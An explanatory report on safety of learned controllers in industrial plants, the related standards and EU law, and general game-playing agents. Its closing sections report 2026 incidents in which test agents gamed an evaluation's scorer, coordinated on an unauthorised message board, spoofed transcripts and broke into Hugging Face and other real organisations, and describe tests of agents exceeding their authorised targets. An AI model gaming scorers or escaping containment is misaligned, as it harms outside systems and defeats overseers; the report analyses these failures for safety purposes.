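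A fallback that protects a limit doesn't ensure good performance within it. During production at the ETA factory, the old rules took over only if the temperature in the middle of the buffer tank fell below 45 °C or rose above 85 °C. The target was 70 °C, so the policy could fall several degrees short without triggering the fallback. Control returned to the policy once the temperature was back in range, which saves operators work but lets a faulty policy repeat its mistake.

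The guarantee no longer holds if the monitor and the fallback are themselves learned, as in SEVI, the safety system for a USB-inserting robot. SEVI's monitor estimates the chance of a future breach, weighting a breach k steps ahead by γᵏ. With γ = 0.9, a breach that was certain to happen in ten steps would score only 0.35. An alarm set at 0.5 would not sound until the breach was six steps away, which may be too late.

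SEVI's recovery policy learned from recordings of people steering the robot back from near-failures. Shithil and Liu report 13.4% to 57.1% fewer unsafe events than with earlier recovery methods, but they claim no formal guarantee. This reduction is useful for a robot arm that would otherwise have no protection during training, but it would not justify removing a safety device such as a pressure-relief valve.

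### Why a clean record cannot replace independent protection

Filters and monitors often use the same sensors as the policy. If a tank's level sensor sticks at 60%, the policy, filter and monitor will all act as though the tank is 60% full while it overflows. A separate float switch would still close the inlet valve.

A controller with a long clean record may still need the switch, because it takes a very long record to show that failures are rare. If failures occur at a constant rate r per hour, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−rT), which falls to 5% when rT is about 3. After T hours without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the rate is therefore about 3/T.

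The 35-day test at Yokkaichi lasted 840 hours, so it could not rule out an average of one failure every 280 hours, or 31 a year. Four years without a failure, about 35,000 hours, would still not rule out one every 11,700 hours. Showing a rate below one in 100,000 hours would take 300,000 hours without a failure, or about 34 years. If one failure occurred, it would take 54 years. Ten plants could collect the hours ten times as fast, but the hours could be combined only if the plants' equipment, policies and conditions were alike.

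These figures also assume that the controller stays the same. Yokogawa installed a revised model at Yokkaichi after the 35-day test, so the test hours are weak evidence about the revised model. Trane's controller retrained its networks every day. If each retrained version counts as a new controller, each had a record of only 24 hours, which could not rule out a failure every 8 hours. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report from the two international standards bodies, warns that continuously improving a model undermines earlier testing, because the model's behaviour moves away from what engineers tested.

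Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on protective systems working correctly. Its basic standard for all kinds of industry is IEC 61508, which uses a probabilistic approach to failure, as Mariani (2023), in *Functional Safety and AI technologies*, explains. The standard defines four safety integrity levels (SILs). For a safety function that operates continuously or often, they correspond to these rates of dangerous failure:

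| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Failure-free years needed to show the upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 34 |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 342 |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 3,420 |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 34,200 |

The levels apply to safety functions, such as the switch that closes the tank's inlet, so a controller designed to save steam, like the Yokkaichi policy, cannot be said to "fail" SIL 1. The table shows how far a good operating record is from the evidence that a safety function needs.

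Engineers can approve a safety function without waiting 342 years because they calculate the rate of random hardware failures from component data and follow strict development rules to prevent design errors. Those rules fit learned software badly, because training data largely determines its behaviour, whereas a conventional program follows a written specification that engineers can check it against.

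A simple switch is also much easier to test, because it has to respond to only one condition. Engineers can raise the float on purpose, and if the switch works 299 times in a row, they can be 95% confident that it fails less than 1% of the time. If the learned controller lets the level reach the switch once a year and the switch fails one time in 100, the tank would overflow about once a century. This estimate holds only if the controller and the switch fail independently, which they would not do if they shared a sensor.

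### Functional-safety standards for AI

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report, covers AI inside a safety function, AI used to design a safety function, and conventional safety functions around equipment that AI controls. Most plants that use RL fall into the last category. For AI components, the report discusses ways to detect when a system should switch to a fallback, and supervision functions that keep a system within safe limits. ISO/IEC also note that mature safety standards do not yet deal with AI, and that some forbid it in safety functions.

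The report describes risks and methods but sets no requirements, so a plant owner cannot use it to show that a neural network meets SIL 2.

A planned successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, would set requirements. These would include conventional safety functions around an AI system, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page of the German standards body DIN. The specification was unfinished in spring 2026. Comments on a committee draft of its examples closed on 11 April, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*.

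### European law after the 2026 amendments

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Their providers must manage risks, keep logs, allow human oversight and test for accuracy and robustness. The EU postponed these duties in the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which took effect on 27 July, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports. The main dates for an industrial controller are now:

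| Rules | Date they apply |
|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation | 20 January 2027 |
| AI Act, stand-alone high-risk systems, including some in critical infrastructure | 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, high-risk systems in regulated products such as lifts | 2 August 2028 |
| AI Act's high-risk requirements, rewritten for machinery | By 2 August 2028 |

Whether a plant controller is high-risk depends largely on whether it is a "safety component". According to the Omnibus's explanatory recitals, an AI system has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Systems meant solely for performance optimisation or automation do not qualify. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation narrowing the scope of the safety component* gives 2 August 2028 as the date the narrower definition starts to apply.

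The high-risk rules would therefore probably not cover a controller that only saves energy, but they could cover a learned monitor that prevents injuries. This gives suppliers a legal reason to build protection from conventional parts, which are also easier to verify. It is less clear how the law will treat an energy-saving controller that could injure someone by failing, because the Act's original definition also covered components whose failure endangers people or property.

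The Omnibus also changed a duty that applies regardless of an AI system's risk level. Companies that provide or use AI systems must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but they no longer have to ensure that this understanding is sufficient.

The EU AI Act covers high-risk systems in use before the relevant date only if their design changes significantly afterwards, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). A company that often retrains a high-risk controller will have to decide when a new version counts as a significant design change.

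Companies may also have little time to use the technical standards meant to help them comply. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026, they had published one harmonised standard, on quality management, according to European Parliament Research's updated briefing *AI Act* (2025). Legal 500 points out that the new dates will not move automatically if the other standards are late.

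The Machinery Regulation covers machines such as industrial robots. If a machine's control system can change its own behaviour, the manufacturer must ensure that the machine stays within its defined task and space, and that people can correct it at any time. These requirements can apply to a learned controller even when it has no safety function.

The Omnibus removed machinery from the AI Act's direct technical requirements for high-risk systems. In principle, manufacturers will no longer need separate assessments under the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*. The European Commission must write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation. Until then, manufacturers can use standards developed for the AI Act to help show compliance, according to the online guide *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*.

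### Official advice for operational technology

In December 2025, nine government agencies from seven countries issued advice for operators of critical infrastructure. The US agency CISA and the Australian Cyber Security Centre led the work, published as CISA and ASD's ACSC's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). The advice is not law, but it is more specific about plant controllers than the AI Act. The agencies recommend that operators:

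- consider whether an established technology would do the job before choosing AI;
- test the system away from production first, and later with real hardware connected;
- set thresholds at which control returns to conventional automation or to people;
- add the AI system's possible failures, and ways to bypass it, to existing safety procedures;
- log its inputs and outputs;
- limit its direct control of equipment when no person is involved.

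The last recommendation is hard to reconcile with closed-loop RL. A controller that acts every five minutes takes 288 actions a day, and a person who had to approve them all would soon stop checking carefully. For systems that change control logic directly, CISA and ASD's ACSC suggest, as a compromise, bringing in a person when a safety threshold or another sensor indicates trouble. They also warn that problems can escalate before operators notice them.

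The agencies prefer designs in which a plant sends data to an AI system without giving that system lasting access to the plant's network. This works for a program that predicts maintenance needs. A cloud-based controller like Google's also has to send commands back, so its operators need to either tightly restrict the return path or run a copy of the policy on site.

Falling back to manual control also requires operators who can still run the process by hand. The agencies warn that operators may lose manual skills by relying on AI. After four years of learned control at Yokkaichi, a new operator might never have run the column by hand through a summer storm. Regular periods of manual operation would preserve those skills.

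### What incident databases can and cannot show

There appears to be no public count of failures by industrial RL controllers. The AI Incident Database, which lists the CoastRunners boat, relies heavily on news reports, and journalists are unlikely to hear about a spoiled batch or a few hours of wasted steam.

Official accident reports can also miss failures of learned controllers. The US Chemical Safety Board requires companies to report accidental releases that cause death, serious injury or substantial property damage. If a learned controller pushes a column towards its limit and an interlock stops it, the company does not have to report the event. Even after a serious accident, an investigator may record a stuck valve or a high level without asking whether the controller was learned. The AI Act will require providers to report serious incidents involving high-risk systems, but most energy-saving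 controllers will probably fall outside that category.

Many failures can therefore occur even if few are reported. If 50 plants use RL controllers and each has one harmful failure every ten years, there will be 20 failures in four years. If each failure has a 1 in 20 chance of becoming public, there is a 36% chance that none of them will.

The number of plants using RL matters as well. If only five did, the expected number of failures over four years would be two, so four years without a report would be unsurprising even if every failure became public. Neither the databases nor the vendors' announcements give the total number of RL controllers in use, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from the public reports.

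For each version of a controller, plant owners could publish its hours in control and how often the filter changed an action, the fallback took over or an interlock tripped. If the fallback took over 30 times in a year, the owner would learn much more about the policy from that count than from the absence of accidents. Google's 2018 account of its cooling system included no such counts.

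## General agents in games, generated worlds and test environments, 2024 to 2026

In 2024, DeepMind introduced SIMA, a single agent for many 3D games, whereas OpenAI Five could play only Dota 2 and GT Sophy can drive only in Gran Turismo. SIMA took the screen image as input, used a virtual keyboard and mouse as a person would, and followed written instructions.

### From SIMA to SIMA 2

The first SIMA agent learned over 600 short skills, such as "climb the ladder", according to Google DeepMind's *SIMA 2* (2025). *Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds* (2024) reports early signs that basic skills carried over to games left out of training, though the agent still could not complete many tasks.

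SIMA 2, the successor to SIMA, is built on Gemini Flash-Lite, a small version of Google's language model (SIMA Team, 2025). Its training began with imitation, and most of the data came from recordings of people playing. Some players described their own actions afterwards. In other sessions, one person gave instructions and another carried them out. A larger Gemini model added reasoning and dialogue to a small set of good recordings.

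As with AlphaStar, RL refined a policy that had first learned from people. Each task consisted of a saved game, an instruction and a program that checked whether the agent had succeeded. The agent earned reward for completing the task or for correctly answering a question about the game.

In the games used for training, SIMA 2 completed 65% of its test tasks, compared with 31% for the first SIMA and 71% for people, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). The tests started from saved games that were not in the training data, but the maps, menus and objects were familiar. The people also knew the games, but they often ran out of time because some tasks allowed only three seconds. They did better without time limits. SIMA 2 remained weak at combat.

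With general knowledge but no training on game actions, Gemini Flash-Lite succeeded in only 3.2% of the automatically scored tasks and the larger Gemini Pro in only 7.0%.

### Games it had not seen

The SIMA Team kept two games out of training: ASKA, a Viking survival game, and MineDojo, a set of tasks in Minecraft. SIMA 2 beat the first SIMA by more than 10 percentage points in each. In MineDojo, it had some success at 26 of 50 kinds of task, compared with two for the first SIMA. ASKA is probably the better test, because Gemini's training data presumably included a lot about Minecraft.

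People new to these games succeeded in about 32% of a sample of ASKA tasks and 19% of a sample of MineDojo tasks. The SIMA Team concludes that SIMA 2 is approaching the level of a first-time player. Those rates cover only first attempts, because people learned the controls and the map within two or three tasks. After an hour of play, people would probably compare much better with the agent. The SIMA Team also warns against drawing strong conclusions from the comparison, since people tended to fail because they ran out of time, while the agent tended to fail because it explored badly.

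Learning to play also weakened some of the model's other abilities. After both stages of training, its score was 8% lower than the original Gemini model's on a coding test, 15% lower on a mathematics test and 20% lower on a science test. The SIMA Team calls this a minor regression, but the drops in mathematics and science seem too large for that description. The loss is a milder form of the forgetting that EA measured in its goalkeeper.

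SIMA 2 can also practise in a new game without human examples. One Gemini model proposes a task, SIMA 2 attempts it, and another Gemini model scores a video of the attempt from 0 to 100, with 50 counting as success. SIMA 2 then trains on the scored attempts. On a fixed set of tasks in the game ASKA, it succeeded on less than a quarter at first and eventually on all of them. Its average score passed that of people with several hours' experience.

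The same judge supplied the reward and measured this progress, so SIMA 2 may partly have learned to do whatever the judge scores highly, as the robot hand learned to look as if it were grasping a ball. In a second, more convincing test, an agent trained in this way and given instructions by a person got much further through ASKA than the original SIMA 2 and built a shelter within an hour.

### A world made one frame at a time

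A general agent needs many environments to practise in, and a learned world model can generate them. DeepMind's Genie 3, announced in August 2025, turns a written description into a scene that a person or agent can move through.

An ordinary game engine stores the position of every object, updates the positions by fixed rules and then draws the picture. Genie 3 instead generates each frame from the earlier frames and the user's latest action, without an explicit 3D model, according to TechTalks' *Why generative world models aren’t ready for real-world applications* (2025). When the user turns away from a table and back again, the table is still there only if the network reproduces it.

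Parker-Holder and Fruchter (2025), in *Genie 3*, write that inaccuracies tend to accumulate in worlds made this way. Genie 3's scenes stay largely consistent for several minutes, and its visual memory reaches back about one minute. At 24 frames a second, a minute contains 1,440 frames. If each new frame had a 99.9% chance of keeping a cup in its place, the cup would still be there after a minute only 24% of the time. At 99.99%, the figure would be 87%. (Real errors are not independent, and the model can sometimes restore an object by referring to earlier frames.)

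These limits have eased only slightly since then. A public prototype released in January 2026 stopped after 60 seconds and did not always follow real physics, according to CommentCaMarche's *Projet Genie*. Google announced Genie 4 on 27 October 2026. The Indian Express' *What is Genie 4, Google’s new world model* reports that it simulates physics better and keeps a scene consistent for up to two minutes, twice as long as Genie 3. Objects can still change abruptly or vanish, according to TechRadar's *Google's new Genie 4 'world model' looks incredible*.

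### How the world's errors become the agent's

In RL terms, the state of a generated world is whatever the model retains of earlier frames. Suppose an agent sees a key in one room, spends 90 seconds looking for a locked door and goes back for the key. If the model's memory covers only a minute, the key may have disappeared. Training will then favour agents that never plan to return for anything. In a real building, where objects stay where they are left, such an agent would waste time searching for things it had already seen.

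Errors in physics can do more harm, because some of them make a task easier. If a generated wall sometimes lets the agent through, pushing at walls will earn more reward on average than walking round them, and more training in the same world would strengthen the habit. A robot with the same policy would hit a real wall. In 2018, Ha and Schmidhuber's agent similarly exploited errors in a learned copy of Doom.

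Faults of this kind are also hard to correct. Sony's engineers could adjust the drag in their table-tennis simulator directly, but Genie 3 has no separate drag term, so its developers would have to change the training data or the network and then check what else had changed.

The SIMA Team trained SIMA 2 in city scenes generated by Genie 3. The agent's scores rose on nearly all the practice tasks, often by 25 points or more, and on most of the test tasks, which took place in generated natural scenes. But Genie 3 made both sets of scenes and Gemini judged both, so the test could not reveal an error that the two sets shared. In most tasks, the agent only had to find its way to something, which requires little contact with objects. The result shows that practice can carry over between generated worlds, but it doesn't show whether practice would carry over to a real machine.

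For now, Genie 3's stated limits rule out many industrial uses. It can't reproduce a real place exactly, it models interactions between several agents poorly, and it runs for only minutes at a time. An agent controlling a tank needs to practise over days of changing inflow and prices.

### ARC-AGI-3 and the software around a model

An agent's score can also depend on the software that connects it to a game. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar, turn-based puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by acting. People can solve all of the games, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

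A harness is the software that connects the model to the game. It shows the game to the model, passes the model's moves back and determines how much of the earlier play the model can still use. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, uses two harnesses. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories, using features that the model's developer designed.

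On 3 September 2026, ARC Prize published results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on both. "Reasoning effort" is a setting for how much the model works through before it answers, and the costs are rounded to the nearest $100:

| Reasoning effort | Score: Standard | Score: Provider Adapter | Cost: Standard | Cost: Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
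| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |

Changing the harness affected Astra's score more than changing the reasoning effort. With the Provider Adapter and no reasoning effort, Astra beat its best Standard result by 34 points. A likely explanation is that a model without its earlier reasoning has to work out parts of the game again. The water tank's policy had a similar difficulty when it could observe the water level but not whether it was rising.

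Both scores are valid. The Standard harness is fairer for comparing models from different companies, while the Provider Adapter is closer to how a customer would use Astra. Comparing scores across the two is a mistake. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that a widely repeated comparison set Astra's 99.9% against the 7.8% that an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored on the Standard harness. TNW had made the same comparison. On the Standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported in July that changing two settings tripled Sol's score.

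Strands Agents, another developer, has since claimed an even higher score with a different model. Its *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports 99.95% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 with Strands' own harness, compared with 30.16% on the official leaderboard. This is a vendor's account of its own product. If it is right, two models whose scores differ by a factor of two on the Standard harness both reach nearly 100% with better harnesses, and the test can no longer distinguish them under those conditions.

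With the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra also needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. The baseline was the median number of actions among members of the public who completed the level. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient. However, it doesn't claim that Astra has general intelligence, and it notes that the games are deterministic and have closed-ended goals. The state of the games also changes only when the player acts, unlike that of a tank or a racing car.

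In a result from October 2026, four agents running Google's Gemini 4 Argon finished Minecraft by defeating its last boss, the Ender Dragon, in about 27 hours. According to Engadget's *Google Gemini 4 agents just beat Minecraft with no human intervention*, they wrote and ran 2,783 programs and died 605 times, at a list price of $810 or $1,620 depending on the rate. A software library gave them structured data about the world and carried out their commands, whereas SIMA 2 plays from the screen. CDN's *Cuatro agentes de IA Gemini se pasan Minecraft sin ayuda humana* adds that the game was on its easy setting and that the researchers documented only one run, so nobody yet knows how often the agents would succeed.

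### Test agents that reached real systems

The Minecraft agents each died about once every 11 minutes, which wasted only time and computing power. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing caused harm outside their test.

The agents were taking ExploitGym, an evaluation of hacking ability, and were supposed to work in isolation from one another and from outside systems, but they attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, over several days. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, a safety research group, spent six days at OpenAI studying the incident. They published their report as *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, about 1,200 agents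 exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 took part in the attack.

The apparent motive was a form of specification gaming. Greenblatt (2026), in a shorter summary under the same title, writes that within four hours the agents had found a general way to cheat on the evaluation. They then spent days trying to make the scorer accept it. The attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked. The CoastRunners boat also gamed its score, but its actions could affect only the simulation.

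OpenAI concluded only on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, that its own agents were probably responsible. noze reports that 7% of the agent transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed. At least one agent refused to take part and called the activity malicious, but a refusal during a test helps only if someone is monitoring for it.

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed similar incidents in which its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April.

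### Pauses, new tests and outside investigators

OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had put a two-week pause on RL training of its latest models for deployment, and it delayed its largest planned RL run until 28 August. Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks. On 20 September, an agent in an OpenAI training run contacted an outside chatbot without permission. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all other tool-based training, evaluation and use of its most capable models. It said it would resume training once it was confident in additional safeguards.

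OpenAI also tested whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without production safeguards and GPT-6 Astra in none, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. GPT-6 Astra's true rate could still be above zero, since even 100 cases without a breach would be compatible with a rate of 3%.

The UK's AI Security Institute got the opposite ranking in a different test, run entirely in simulation with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off. A pre-release version of Astra attacked targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol. The two tests used different tasks and safeguards, so both results can be correct. Good behaviour in one test environment may therefore not carry over to another, which is again the problem of distribution shift.

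On the day Wijk and colleagues published their findings, OpenAI released its own 37-page account, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* objected to the restrictive terms OpenAI had set, and asked for the kind of independence that US transport accident investigators have. METR wants future investigators to be able to rerun the models, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour, as The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports. Searching the training data matters particularly for RL, because if training had rewarded similar cheating before, repairing the test environment would not remove that behaviour from the policy.

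### Harmless only while closed

The usual argument for training in a simulator is that mistakes there, such as an overflow, cause no real damage. This holds as long as the agent's actions can affect only the simulation. That is a safe assumption for an agent such as GT Sophy, which can only steer, accelerate and brake. OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents left their arena, but the space outside it was also part of the simulation.

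Agents that write and run programs have a far wider choice of actions, and some of those actions may work on any computer they can reach. Running many copies at once, as is usual, increases the danger. If each of 1,200 agents independently had a 1 in 10,000 chance of reaching an outside system during an evaluation, the chance that at least one would is 11%. Over ten such evaluations, it is 70%. Agents that share what they find are not independent, so hundreds of them can quickly start doing what one has discovered.

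Researchers told Axios that security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable (*AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, 2026). Training that discourages agents from leaving their assignment should help, but it can't replace containment, which has to hold when an agent behaves badly. A tank needs a float switch for the same reason, even if its pump controller usually works well.

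The same applies to a simple policy if its simulator is connected to a plant. A simulated tank may use live readings from the real one and share its control network. If someone enters the wrong address for the simulator's output, the agent's early, nearly random actions will move the real pump. The policy would not need hacking skills or any intention to leave the simulation. A data link that carries readings out of the plant but no commands back would prevent this, whatever the agent tried.
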